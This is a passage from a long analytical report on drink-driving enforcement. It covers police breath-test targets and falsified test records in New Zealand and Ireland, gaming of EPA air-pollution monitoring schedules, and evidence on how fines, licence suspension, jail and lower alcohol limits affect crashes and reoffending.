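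Police officers presumably care about catching drunk drivers, which leaves some room for a bonus. Suppose an officer has ten hours for breath tests. On a quiet morning road, the officer can do 60 tests. If 0.5 per cent of drivers are drunk, the officer catches 0.3 drunk drivers on average. Late at night, the officer can do only 20 tests in the same time, because there are fewer cars and each arrest takes time, but 10 per cent of drivers are drunk, so the officer catches two. The officer can also work the night shift at an easy pace, doing 12 tests and catching 1.2 drunk drivers.

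Suppose each catch is worth $60 to the officer in professional satisfaction, and the officer would need $60 to make up for the extra effort of working at full pace, morning or night. Without a bonus, the officer takes it easy, because the extra 0.8 catches from working at full pace at night are worth only $48. A bonus of more than $1.50 a test makes the extra effort at night worthwhile, since the eight extra tests then cover the missing $12. Moving to the morning adds 40 tests but loses 1.7 catches, worth $102, so the officer switches once the bonus passes $2.55 a test.

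| Bonus per test | Shift the officer chooses | Tests | Drunk drivers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Night, easy pace | 12 | 1.2 |
| $2 | Night, full pace | 20 | 2 |
| $3 | Morning, full pace | 60 | 0.3 |

The $3 bonus has cut catches by 85 per cent, but a chief who looked only at the number of tests would think it three times as effective as the $2 one. A weak reward is best here because it makes officers work harder without giving them enough reason to change shifts.

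The table also oversimplifies by treating catches as the goal. A driver who meets a roadblock on the way to work may decide not to drive home from the pub that evening, so morning tests may deter drink-driving even when they catch no one. Paying the officer for each catch would bring him or her back to the night shift, but it would also reward the police when fewer drivers are deterred.

Another remedy in the multitask model is to restrict the worker's freedom to switch tasks. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, does this in its *Road Policing Investment Programme 2024–2027* (2024), which requires 65 per cent of annual tests (2.145 million of 3.3 million) to take place at times of high or extreme alcohol risk. If the officer on the $3 bonus had to meet the same share, he would earn the most by working about eight and a half hours at night and one and a half in the morning. That produces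 26 tests and 1.7 catches, nearly as good as the full night shift. With this rule in place, the chief can offer a stronger reward.

### Tests from a moving car

When the New Zealand government set a new breath-test target, the transport minister said police had reached 3 million tests in only two of the previous ten years (Coughlan, 2024). The government also made about 5 per cent of the road-policing budget depend on results, an approach that RNZ (2024) described as untested. Police would receive NZ$6 million each quarter, or $24 million a year, if they met all five measures, two for breath tests and three for speeding tickets (NZTA, 2024). In the first quarter they beat the main breath-test target by 20 per cent but fell 11 per cent short of the target for speeding tickets on open roads, so they lost the $6 million (Newstalk ZB, *Police miss out on $6m in funding*, 2024).

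In August 2025 police staff were trying out a new mapping tool when they noticed an officer who had recorded 11 breath tests in five minutes over 3.5 kilometres. That implies an average speed of about 42 kilometres an hour, and the records showed no traffic stop or checkpoint. RNZ's *How police discovered 30,000 'falsely or erroneously' recorded breath tests* (2025) describes the audit that followed. Each device stores the time and position of every test, so analysts looked for consecutive tests on the same device, no more than 90 seconds apart, whose positions implied a speed above 20 kilometres an hour. New Zealand Police's *Proactive Release of Breath Screening Test issue information* (2026) gives the total as 30,961 tests between July 2024 and September 2025, or 0.58 per cent of all tests. About 130 officers faced disciplinary proceedings.

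This method cannot catch an officer who fakes tests while parked. NZTA held back funding and commissioned an independent analysis from the consultancy WSP, which at first found up to 111,000 anomalous tests. WSP flagged many of these because they followed one another faster than it thought a checkpoint could process drivers. Sherwood reports in *More 'irregular' police breath tests than first thought, data shows* that WSP dropped this check after police objected that an efficient checkpoint can manage less than 20 seconds between drivers. Such short intervals are at least physically possible, since the device needs up to 15 seconds to reset. WSP's final figure was 42,678 anomalous tests.

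Nobody will trace the extra 12,000 or so tests to individual officers. They are a statistical estimate, and police said that finding the people responsible would mean investigating every officer and every checkpoint (Sherwood, 2026, *Police say staff probe into additional irregular breath tests 'impractical'*). The true number of false tests could be well above 42,678, depending on how many of the very fast sequences were real.

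It is harder to establish whether the money caused the cheating. In an internal analysis, police thought it almost certain that most of the tests recorded in motion were not legitimate, and that some staff had simulated tests to improve their statistics. Irregular tests also rose sharply from July to October 2024, just after the scheme began, and then gradually declined. But the audit went back only to July 2024, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and officers may have been faking tests for years. The payment also went to the police force as a whole. In RNZ's *Police across NZ involved in falsifying alcohol breath tests* (2025), Acting Deputy Commissioner Jill Rogers said that individual officers had no breath-test targets, and that there was no pressure because the force had beaten the national target by about 900,000 legitimate tests.

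The second part of this defence is weaker than it sounds, because a force can be well over its target in June while a sergeant still asks in September why one team has done so few tests. This part of the defence also doesn't explain why anyone would bother to fake a test.

### Checkpoints on paper

Ireland's police had a much larger discrepancy, and investigators found no sign that anyone had gained from it. In April 2014 the transport minister passed on an anonymous letter alleging that officers were not running their checkpoints and were inflating breath test numbers. An early regional check was useless because it compared figures from different periods. The force eventually compared its records with those of the Medical Bureau of Road Safety, which reads the counter on each breath-testing device at its six-monthly calibration. In March 2017 the force admitted claiming two million tests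 for 2012 to 2016 when the true figure was just over one million, as The Irish Times' *Garda exaggerated drink driving breath tests by 100 per cent* reported.

The force's own inquiry, *M.A.T./M.I.T. Checkpoint Examination* (O'Sullivan, 2017), found that between June 2009 and April 2017 officers recorded 3,498,400 tests on the police computer, 71 per cent more than the 2,040,179 recorded on the devices. Crowe Horwath's *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing* (2017) suggested that the real excess might be higher by 400,000 or more, because tests after crashes and at ordinary traffic stops had inflated the device count.

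Crowe Horwath's team spoke to more than 400 officers and concluded that they were under more pressure over checkpoints than over tests. Senior officers authorised far more checkpoints than anyone could run. One reported scheduling ten in the hope of getting three. Officers on patrol, some with six or seven urgent calls waiting, felt they would have to explain any checkpoint they missed, so some recorded missed checkpoints as done. The computer would not accept a checkpoint as valid with zero tests, so officers who invented a checkpoint had to invent tests too. Senior officers often insisted that there were no targets, although several divisions had published them.

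Confusion may explain much of the excess. The form had a field for the number of vehicles "stopped and controlled", which call-takers understood as the number of drivers tested and many officers understood as the number of cars that stopped. Officers did not receive a definition until 2016, when it appeared on page 829 of a 913-page document. Memory was also unreliable. As an experiment, one officer kept the used mouthpieces from a checkpoint, guessed afterwards that there had been about 20 tests, and then counted 13 mouthpieces.

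O'Sullivan tried to separate deliberate inflation from error using a random sample of 2,136 checkpoint records. Extrapolating from the sample to the whole period gave an estimate of between 106,177 and 318,530 inflated tests, or 7 to 22 per cent of the discrepancy. This probably underestimates the cheating, because a plausible false number is hard to spot afterwards. Still, it would be wrong to describe all 1.46 million missing tests as fabricated.

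The Journal's *RSA says people may have been killed or injured* reports that Ireland's Road Safety Authority said the exaggerated test figures, combined with few detections, might have led the force to move officers away from roads policing. A commander who sees records of thousands of negative tests that never took place will conclude that drivers are more sober than they are. Nobody has shown that officers were moved for this reason, but this is the damage Campbell had in mind.

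Ease of faking seems to explain the difference between the two countries better than the size of the reward does. A New Zealand officer had to operate a device that recorded its position, whereas an Irish officer could give a number over the phone. New Zealand put $24 million a year at risk yet found irregularities in about 1 per cent of tests, while Ireland offered no known payment and had an excess of 71 per cent. The figures are not quite comparable, because Ireland's investigators assumed the device count was correct, when some of the tests it recorded could also have been false. That happened in the Australian state of Victoria, where a 2018 investigation found more than 258,000 tests in which officers had blown into the device themselves or covered the straw with a finger, according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Fake breath tests are bad. The police response is worse*.

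### Clean air every sixth day

The breath-test inquiries could count false records but could not show what would have happened without the incentive. A study of American air pollution comes closer to showing this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air, and a county that exceeds the limits can face tighter rules for its factories and lose federal highway money. Monitoring a site daily costs roughly twice as much as monitoring it every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes the monitoring dates a year in advance.

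Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure air quality on the five unmonitored days of each six-day monitoring cycle. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution in the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was over 7 per cent when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been good.

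The gap is hard to explain as a coincidence because very little else follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap at sites with daily monitors. Where the EPA had closed a six-day monitor, the gap disappeared, although the calendar still showed which days would have been monitored.

The satellite data cannot show who was responsible or which factory cut back, because each reading, taken at about 10:30 in the morning, covers the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide. Zou infers that local governments played a part, because they risk the penalties and were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings asking people to drive less. But the schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, and the forecast might fully justify an individual warning.

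Local operators can also skip readings. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Such patterns can help inspectors decide where to start looking, but do not prove intent.

In inspection-game terms, the EPA had solved the commitment problem by promising a rate of checking and keeping to it, but it made the mistake of announcing the dates as well. Random dates would remove the opportunity to time pollution around the checks, though they would be more expensive to administer. Checking more often also helps. On a three-day schedule, Zou found a gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days of less than 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, although there were signs of gaming at some sites far from a daily monitor.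 Police can likewise publicise how many roadblocks there will be but keep the locations secret.

### When a gamed target still helps

Gaming makes a measure less accurate, but whether the target has made things worse depends on what people would have done without it. In Zou's study, when monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that had previously counted and changed little on the others. Local authorities had therefore been making the air cleaner on monitored days without making it noticeably dirtier the rest of the time. Their gaming made the air look better in official readings than it was, but the mo­nitoring schedule still reduced pollution slightly. The reduction was 1.6 per cent on one day in six, or under 0.3 per cent on average.

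There is better evidence that New Zealand's target worked, at least in getting police to test drivers. Police recorded more than 4.2 million tests in the scheme's first year. Even if all 111,000 anomalies that WSP first identified were false tests from that year, more than 4 million real tests would remain, and police had seldom reached 3 million in a year before. In the second year they recorded 4.07 million tests, 69 per cent of them at high-risk times, according to the Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport's *Road Safety Objectives Report* (2026). Police were therefore not reaching these totals mainly by testing at quiet times.

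The money cannot fully explain the result, because police had already reached 3 million the year before it was offered. The government then raised the target to 3.3 million. Raising a target after people do well is risky, because they may hold back next time to avoid a harder one (economists call this the ratchet effect).

The multitask model predicts that police would neglect work outside the five paid measures, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2025/26 they fell 28 per cent short of their unpaid target for recording seat-belt offences, but exceeded their unpaid target for mobile-phone offences by 34 per cent. The seat-belt shortfall might mean that officers had stopped looking, or that more people were wearing belts.

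It is still unclear whether the extra tests kept drunk drivers off the road. Rogers pointed out that alcohol-related deaths in 2024 were the lowest in recent history, but the scheme covered only the second half of that year. In the first three months of 2026, 88 people died on New Zealand's roads, more than the average for the same months since 2021. That figure includes deaths from every cause, and NZTA was reviewing its alcohol data because of problems with how crash records had coded alcohol. The target clearly increased testing, but the value of that increase depends on how far testing deters drivers.

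Designers can make gaming harder by using several measures. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled people who manipulate the data that lenders and others use to score them, and found that averaging several scoring models reduces the harm from manipulation. A second record that nobody has a reason to falsify also helps. Satellites exposed the six-day cycle, and calibration records exposed the Irish counts.

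A second record may lose this advantage once it becomes the official measure. Since August 2017 the Irish police computer has calculated the number of tests from the counter on the device. An officer can no longer inflate the figure with a guess over the phone, but could still blow into the device, as officers in Victoria did.

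## Changes in the law: what tougher drink-driving penalties did to whole populations

A tougher law changes the threatened penalty for every driver at once, so researchers can look for general deterrence by comparing crashes before and after the change, although this comparison is harder than it seems.

### Working out what a law did

Suppose a state has 600 drink-driving deaths a year, and the number has been falling by 30 a year. It passes a tougher law, and the next year there are 550. The state could have expected 570 without the law, so the law accounts for only about 20 of the 50 fewer deaths. In an interrupted time-series study, researchers do this calculation month by month. They fit the trend and seasonal pattern from before the law, project them forward, and measure the gap between the projection and what happened.

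That gap may have another cause, such as a mild winter or a rise in petrol prices. One check is to look at daytime crashes, which rarely involve drink. If they fall as much as late-night ones, the drink-driving law is probably not the reason. Another is to compare places that changed the law with places that didn't, an approach called difference-in-differences. If deaths fall by 12 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent in the second, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 4 percentage points.

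Neither check helps much when several measures are introduced together. American legislatures passed 729 drink-driving laws between 1981 and 1986, more than 14 per state, according to *General Deterrence of Drunk Driving* (Evans, Neville and Graham, 1991). Policing can change at the same time as the law. León, in Mexico, raised its penalties in December 2018 and also stepped up checkpoints and ran a publicity campaign. *Impact of an enhanced sobriety checkpoints programme and publicity campaign* reports that alcohol-related collisions over the next year were 38 per cent lower than in a weighted mix of similar Mexican towns. Nobody can say how much of that difference was due to the penalties. Insurance claims for collisions did not fall, so part of the change may have been in what the police recorded.

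Legislators also tend to act after a terrible year or a notorious crash. An unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if the law doesn't change.

### Fines

Wagenaar, Maldonado-Molina and colleagues (2007), in *General deterrence effects of U.S. statutory DUI fine and jail penalties*, followed fatal crashes in 32 US states for 324 months. In the 26 states that introduced mandatory minimum fines, the number of drivers in fatal crashes with a BAC of 0.08 per cent or more then fell by an average of 8 per cent, or 13 drivers per state per year. The estimates varied so widely between states that the researchers concluded only that fines may work in some of them. NHTSA cites the same study as evidence that fines do little. That seems too harsh given the average fall, but nobody could use the study to predict the effect of a fine in another state.

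Fines have a clearer effect on some other traffic offences. After Dutch speeding fines rose in 2008 and 2010, researchers estimated that each 1 per cent increase cut speeding by 0.23 per cent, according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Studies of red-light offences in Israel and the United States found a similar figure. The Dutch estimate comes from roads where cameras time every car over a fixed distance. These cameras are never diverted to more urgent work, so there is no commitment problem, and it follows from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument that the size of the fine should matter.

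Drunk drivers face no such system. In *Threat of jail time doesn’t keep drunken drivers off the road* (2007), James Fell, an American traffic safety researcher, estimated that drivers make an average of 50 to 200 drunk trips before they are caught or crash. SWOV suggests that heavier penalties might also do little because many drink-drivers are dependent on alcohol, existing penalties are already fairly severe, and some drivers seem to believe that being caught once makes them less likely to be caught again.

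### Losing the licence

A court can suspend an American driver's licence after a drink-driving conviction, or the authorities can suspend it soon after the driver fails or refuses a breath test, without waiting for a trial. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina compared the two policies in *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (2007), using fatal crashes in 46 states from 1976 to 2002. Laws allowing suspension before conviction cut alcohol-related fatal crash involvement by 5 per cent, which they estimated saved at least 800 lives a year nationally. The effect was similar whether drivers had drunk a little or a great deal. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect.

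They concluded that the speed of punishment matters more than its severity. Wagenaar said at the time that a drink-driving case takes six months to a year to get through the courts, and he compared the delay to disciplining a child long after the event.

This is the best available evidence that speed matters, but the two kinds of law also differ in certainty. Suspension before conviction doesn't depend on the probability of conviction, one of the links in Nagin's chain. Drivers who bargain the charge down or are acquitted still lose their licences, which they would keep if suspension required a conviction. Ordinary discounting also explains too little of the difference in effect. Someone who discounts the future at a rate of 50 per cent a year still gives a ban that starts in 12 months two-thirds of the weight of an immediate one. If a prompt ban cuts crashes by 5 per cent, the later one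 should cut them by about 3 per cent. Either drivers care much less about the future than that, or the greater certainty of prompt suspension accounts for some of the difference.

In 2019 New South Wales began letting police handle many first offences with an on-the-spot fine and licence suspension instead of a court case. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice found that this reduced court appearances and made licence loss more certain.

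### Jail

Of the 32 states in the study of fines, 18 introduced mandatory minimum jail terms. Fatal single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve drink, fell by 6 per cent. The number of drivers in fatal crashes who had a BAC between 0.01 and 0.07 per cent fell by 9 per cent, but the number with a higher BAC did not change significantly. This is odd for a deterrent, because most of the drivers who could have been jailed were in the higher group. Perhaps cautious people cut down from two drinks to one, or perhaps something other than jail was making moderate drinkers safer. Wagenaar and colleagues concluded that mandatory jail had little effect. Fatal crashes fell significantly in five of the 18 states, but two of those had brought in other drink-driving measures at the same time.

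An earlier review of 18 studies, which NHTSA cites, reached a similar conclusion and warned that mandatory jail might even increase crashes. NHTSA says that sentences of about 48 hours for first offenders may be an exception.

Chile provides stronger evidence that jail can deter. In March 2012 it lowered its main limit from 0.05 to 0.03 per cent and lengthened licence suspensions. In September 2014 it left the limit alone and introduced at least a year in prison for drink-drivers who killed or severely injured someone. (The second law also made it a crime to flee the scene or refuse a test, which made avoidance less attractive.) García-Echalar and Rau (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Penalties in Drunk Driving Laws*, analysed 48,019 alcohol-related accidents between 2009 and 2018, adjusting for fuel sales and the number of police stops. They estimated these changes in accidents:

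| Law | At once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: lower limit, longer suspensions | −34% | −24% | −12% |
| 2014: prison for causing death or severe injury | −22% | −27% | −31% |

On these figures the effect of the 2012 law faded, while the effect of the prison law grew. But that growth depends on what the model assumes would have happened without the prison law. The model assumes that the 2012 law would have kept losing its effect at the same rate, even past zero, so that by September 2016 it would have been adding 25 per cent to accidents. The estimated effect of the prison law includes preventing this imaginary increase. Compared with the trend before 2012, the same coefficients put accidents 26 per cent lower just after the prison law and about 13 per cent lower two years later. Accidents dropped sharply in 2014, but it is much less certain that the drop lasted.

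The drop may not have been due to prison alone either, because the law followed a public campaign whose publicity could have changed behaviour by itself. The campaign was over the death of nine-month-old Emilia Silva, whose parents' car was hit by a driver with a BAC of 0.19 per cent.

García-Echalar and Rau found no significant effect on deaths from either law. This is weak evidence that the laws failed, because the average Chilean region had less than one alcohol-related road death a month. The best estimate is that the prison law immediately reduced deaths by 21 per cent, almost the same as for accidents, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise. There is still reason to think that deaths responded less than accidents did. Alcohol tests from the Santiago region showed lower readings among moderate drinkers after each law but no change among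 the heaviest, and drivers at 0.08 per cent or above accounted for 79 per cent of the deaths. A separate study of the 2012 law, *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration*, did find fewer alcohol-related deaths.

### A limit of zero

Argentina's provinces have gone further than Chile by cutting the limit from 0.05 per cent to zero, starting with Córdoba in 2014. In *Not a Sip*, Ramasco (2025) compared counties that had adopted the zero limit with counties that had not. Deaths did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 6 per cent. Injuries rose by 5 to 7 per cent.

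Ramasco's explanation is a failure of marginal deterrence. The old limit gave someone who had drunk two glasses of wine a legal reason to refuse a third. Under the new limit, driving after one glass is an offence and the penalty is the same however high the reading, so a person who is going to drive anyway may as well have the third. After the change, more people in surveys reported having more than two drinks.

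This fits the theory well, but the injury figures include crashes that had nothing to do with alcohol. The counties that adopted the zero limit also started with more injuries, 294 per 100,000 people against 189 elsewhere, so they may not be comparable to the others. It is safer to conclude that the zero limit did not save many lives than that it hurt people.

Scotland's smaller cut in 2014, from 80 milligrams to 50, did not reduce accidents either. The researchers blamed poor enforcement, according to *A lower drink drive limit in Scotland is not linked to reduced*, a summary from the British health research funder NIHR. The British government plans a lower limit in its new Road Safety Strategy, and the University of Bath's *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders* argues that the results will depend on the measures that go with it.

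### Raising every penalty together

In 1998 New South Wales doubled its statutory penalties for drink-driving. Briscoe, in *The impact of increased drink-driving penalties on recidivism rates in NSW*, found that sentences became significantly heavier, although courts could have undone the law by sentencing as before. *Raising the bar* examined road accidents per 100,000 registered vehicles and found that three types of non-fatal accident became more common, including single-vehicle accidents at night, the type most likely to involve drink.

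A rise in three types of accident at once suggests a wider cause than the heavier penalties, such as more driving or fuller reporting. The penalties could still, in theory, cause accidents, for example by sending drunk drivers onto dark back roads. More driving or fuller reporting may have hidden a small benefit from the penalties, but probably not a large one. Briscoe found less reoffending among the drivers who received the heavier sentences, but only outside Sydney.

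The Netherlands raised fines and sped up licence suspension in 1992, after which drink-driving increased slightly. SWOV's *How effective are heavier penalties?* attributes this partly to a steep fall in enforcement over the same period. Tsebelis's game predicts this combination of a heavier penalty, fewer checks and no lasting fall in offending. One case cannot confirm the theory, since Dutch police may have cut their checks because of budgets or other priorities. The fall in enforcement also makes the Dutch case a poor test of severity, because drivers faced a heavier penalty but a smaller chance of receiving it. The case suggests that faster suspension is not enough if police seldom check drivers.

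Abolishing penalties could still make police checks less effective. Transportøkonomisk institutt (2022), a Norwegian transport research institute, found it hard to show that most measures other than police checks directly reduce drink-driving, but it considers alcohol limits and sanctions necessary for the checks to work.

### The long fall in deaths

Most of these effects are small compared with the fall in deaths over two generations. Drink-driving killed about 1,450 people in the United Kingdom in 1980 and 220 in 2020, according to Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024). The latest official figures, in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026), also put deaths in 2024 at 220, with a range of 190 to 250. Between those years, deaths rose, and in 2022 they reached their highest level since 2009.

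Works in Progress starts its American series at about 28,000 deaths in 1980, but comparable estimates begin only in 1982. *Drunk Driving Deaths Increase Slightly in 2015* reports that 21,113 people died in 1982 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or above. By NHTSA's count, the number had fallen to 9,865 by 2011 and risen to 13,599 in 2021. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) gives 11,904 for 2024.

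Roads and cars also became safer over this period, and emergency care improved, which would have cut drink-driving deaths even if people had kept drinking and driving as before. We can roughly allow for this by estimating how many drink-driving deaths there would have been if they had changed at the same rate as other road deaths.

| | Drink-driving deaths | Other road deaths | Drink-driving deaths had they followed the others |
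|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1980 | 1,450 | about 4,550 | |
| Britain, 2024 | 220 | about 1,400 | about 450 |
| United States, 1982 | 21,113 | about 22,900 | |
| United States, 2024 | 11,904 | about 27,350 | about 25,200 |

Drink-driving deaths fell by 85 per cent in Britain and 44 per cent in America, but almost all of the difference comes from other improvements in British road safety. In both countries, drink-driving deaths are about half what they would have been if they had changed at the same rate as other road deaths.

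Nearly all of this extra improvement happened early. In Britain, the share of road deaths involving a driver over the limit fell from 26 per cent in 1979 to 15 per cent in 1989. It has stayed between 12 and 18 per cent since, and was 14 per cent in 2024. In the United States, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, the share fell from 48 per cent in 1982 to 30 per cent by 1997 and has stayed at roughly that level.

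### Whether social norms did the rest

Works in Progress argues that punishment started the decline in drink-driving and that social norms then caused most of it. Police catch more drunk drivers and courts punish them, which persuades some people to stop. Drink-driving becomes rarer and therefore less normal, so those who still do it feel more shame and their friends are more willing to take away their keys. This persuades more people to stop, making it rarer still. In the end only a few persistent offenders carry on, because they don't much care what other people think.

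The argument adds one term to Becker's rule:

drive drunk if b > p × F + m

Here m is the moral cost of the trip, which grows as drink-driving becomes rarer. A driver who values a drunk trip at $15 and faces an expected fine of $10 will take it if m is zero. Once m reaches $6, he won't drive, even though policing and the penalty are the same. A fixed penalty could therefore reduce drink-driving far more over 20 years than a study of its first two years would find.

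There is some evidence for the last step. In 2002 and 2003 a campaign in western Montana told young adults, accurately, that four in five of their peers did not drink and drive. More young adults there than in the east of the state came to believe that others used a sober designated driver, more said they used one themselves, and alcohol-related road deaths fell slightly by comparison. The campaign changed behaviour without changing any penalty, but it did not test whether punishment changes norms, which is the step the argument most depends on.

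Works in Progress credits norms mainly because of the size of the decline. It says drink-driving fell to about a fifth of its former level, far more than studies of deterrence would predict, and that norms must explain the rest. But excluding the effect of other road safety improvements, deaths fell by only about half. Ten laws that each cut deaths by 7 per cent would achieve that. Few laws will have cut deaths by that much, but the United States passed hundreds of them.

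The population of drivers also changed. In *Statistical Analysis of Alcohol-Related Driving Trends, 1982-2005*, a study for NHTSA, Dang (2008) modelled the share of drivers in fatal crashes who had a BAC of 0.08 per cent or more. In the model, this share fell from 34.9 per cent to 21.4 per cent by 1998. An older population and more women drivers account for 7.5 percentage points of that fall, state laws for 5.5, and lower alcohol consumption for 0.5. The model left out norms, policing and campaign groups, so the 5.5 points attributed to laws probably include some of their effects. Even if norms caused all 5.5 points, they would account for about two-fifths of the decline.

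Two of the five types of law in Dang's model set blood-alcohol limits for all drivers, one set a near-zero limit for drivers under 21, one raised the drinking age to 21, and one took away the licence of anyone who failed or refused a test. None imposed heavier fines or longer jail terms.

Changing attitudes may also lead to tougher laws. Britain raised the maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving from five years to ten in 1993, and later to life, after most of the fall in the drink-driving share. Works in Progress suggests that the public accepts harsher penalties once most people have stopped offending. If so, some of the benefit that before-and-after studies attribute to a new law may come from the change in attitudes that allowed it to pass.

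The flat line since the 1990s is harder to interpret, but it may mean that everyone who is going to adopt the norm already has. American roadside surveys support this, since the share of night-time drivers at 0.08 per cent or above fell from 4.3 per cent in 1996 to 2.2 per cent in 2007. In the fatal crashes used for comparison, however, the share fell only from 33.1 to 32 per cent, according to a survey report quoted by Drug Policy Facts. Many ordinary drinkers seem to have stopped driving drunk without much effect on deaths, perhaps because heavier drinkers cause most of those deaths. In 2024, 68 per cent of American drink-driving deaths involved a driver at 0.15 per cent or above.

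The norm against drink-driving also looks too fragile to support the argument. Between 2019 and 2021, American drink-driving deaths rose by 33 per cent, while other road deaths rose by 13 per cent. The pandemic was an unusual time, but if not driving drunk were a settled habit, drink-driving deaths should not have risen so much faster than other road deaths.

Most of the remaining offenders have no recent drink-driving conviction. According to NHTSA, only 6 per cent of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or above in fatal crashes in 2024 had been convicted of drink-driving in the previous five years. Many of the others may have offended before without being caught.

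## Court and ticket records: what punishment did to the people punished

Court records follow individual offenders, so they can show whether people given heavier penalties later offended less, but a simple comparison gives the wrong answer. In *The deterrent effect of higher fines on recidivism*, Moffatt and Poynton (2007) traced more than 73,000 drivers fined by New South Wales courts between 1998 and 2000, about 38,800 of them for drink-driving. Among drink-drivers in the middle band of alcohol readings, those who returned to court for another driving offence within five years had been fined an average of A$741, compared with A$680 for those who did not. This is more likely because magistrates give larger fines to people they judge, often correctly, to be likely to reoffend than because larger fines cause reoffending.

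Researchers therefore look for drivers who received different penalties for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to reoffend. Such differences can arise by chance in two ways.

### The luck of the reading and the luck of the judge

Suppose the limit is 0.08 per cent and two drivers give readings of 0.079 and 0.080. The difference is much smaller than the effect of one drink, and neither driver could have aimed for an exact reading, because it also depends on body weight, food and how fast someone drank. Only the second driver counts as over the limit. If drivers just above the limit reoffend less than drivers just below it, the penalty is the likely reason. In this regression discontinuity design, researchers usually fit one line to reoffending rates below the limit and another to rates above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the limit. They also check whether readings cluster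 just below the limit, which would suggest that drivers or police were manipulating them.

The other kind of luck is which magistrate hears the case. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 drivers to each of two magistrates, and one jails 60 while the other jails 40. If 20 of the strict magistrate's drivers reoffend and 22 of the lenient one's do, then the 20 extra jail terms prevented two people from reoffending. Jail cut the reoffending rate of those 20 drivers by 10 percentage points.

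The threshold design measures the effect of punishment only on drivers near 0.08, not on those at 0.25, and comparing magistrates can't show how jail affects drivers whom every magistrate would jail. Strict magistrates may also differ from lenient ones in other ways. Moffatt and Poynton repeat a warning from an earlier study of the same courts that magistrates who listen carefully to defendants may also punish them less, and that defendants may be responding to the fair hearing. Both designs measure only specific deterrence, because everyone in the data has already been stopped by the police.

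### Larger fines

In their main analysis, Moffatt and Poynton first modelled who received a heavy penalty, using age, previous offences, plea and other factors. The variation this model left unexplained might reflect things the magistrate knew but the records left out, such as a supportive family, so their model of reoffending corrected for it. With this correction, neither the size of the fine nor the length of the driving ban had a significant effect on whether drink-drivers came back to court.

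That does not show that fines make no difference. For the middle band, the largest group, the estimate implies that doubling the average fine of $696 would cut returns to court by about 12 per cent, with a margin of error running from a cut of roughly a quarter to a slight rise. For the highest readings, the estimated effect is close to zero.

The correction also requires facts that influence the penalty but are unrelated to reoffending. One that Moffatt and Poynton chose was the number of other offences the driver faced at the same hearing. This is hard to accept, since someone convicted of three offences at once is presumably more likely to reoffend, and they concede the point in a note. When they tried another method, larger fines did significantly reduce reoffending in the low and middle bands.

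Weatherburn and Moffatt (2011), in *Specific Deterrent Effect of Higher Fines on Drink-Driving Offenders*, compared drink-drivers in New South Wales who came by chance before magistrates who set substantially different fines. Drivers sentenced by stricter magistrates were not significantly less likely to reoffend. This is better evidence than the earlier study's because it does not depend on guessing which facts are unrelated to reoffending, but it covers only the range of fines those magistrates imposed. Almost all the drink-drivers in the earlier study also lost their licences, so a few hundred dollars more in fines may have mattered little to them by comparison.

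### Crossing the limit

In Washington State, drivers over the limit face penalties well beyond a fine, including loss of their licence. The ordinary limit is 0.08 per cent, and above 0.15 the offence is aggravated and the penalties are heavier. *Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen, 2015) used police breath tests from 1999 to 2007 and followed each driver for four years. It counted drivers as reoffending if police tested them again on suspicion of drink-driving, or if they refused a test. The table combines Hansen's averages from court records with the statutory periods of licence loss.

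| | Just below 0.08 | Change at 0.08 | Just below 0.15 | Change at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fine (US dollars) | 524 | +160 | 919 | +74 |
| Average jail term | 8.6 days | +3.8 days | 19.4 days | +1.4 days |
| Sent to hear victims of drunk drivers speak | 58% | +17 points | 67% | no clear change |
| Licence loss for a first offence | none | +90 days | 90 days | +275 days |
| Reoffended within four years | 10.3% | −2 points | 12.5% | −1 point |

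Reoffending falls by about 17 per cent at a reading of 0.08 and by about a further 9 per cent at 0.15. Courts evidently punished many drivers just below 0.08 too, presumably for reckless driving or other charges. In the court records, 69 per cent of drivers with a reading of 0.079 received a fine and 31 per cent received some jail time. The 17 per cent fall therefore reflects the difference between heavier and lighter sanctions, and the effect of punishment compared with none could be larger.

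A driver can also lower his chance of another test without drinking less. He might take back roads or concentrate harder on staying in lane, and Hansen accepts that more attentive drunk driving could explain some of the fall. Crashes are a useful check because taking a road without police does not prevent them. Drivers just above 0.08 were 0.3 percentage points less likely to later have a crash in which police tested them for alcohol, from a base of 0.8 per cent. So at least some of the improvement at the ordinary limit seems to be real. At 0.15, the crash estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

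The suspended licence does not explain the result at 0.08 either. The difference in reoffending was largest between day 91 and the end of the first year, when most of these drivers could legally drive again. If the suspension alone had caused it, most of the difference should have appeared in the first 90 days. The effect weakened with time. Crossing 0.08 reduced reoffending by 30 per cent over the first two years, but over six years the reduction was only 10 per cent among drivers with no earlier test.

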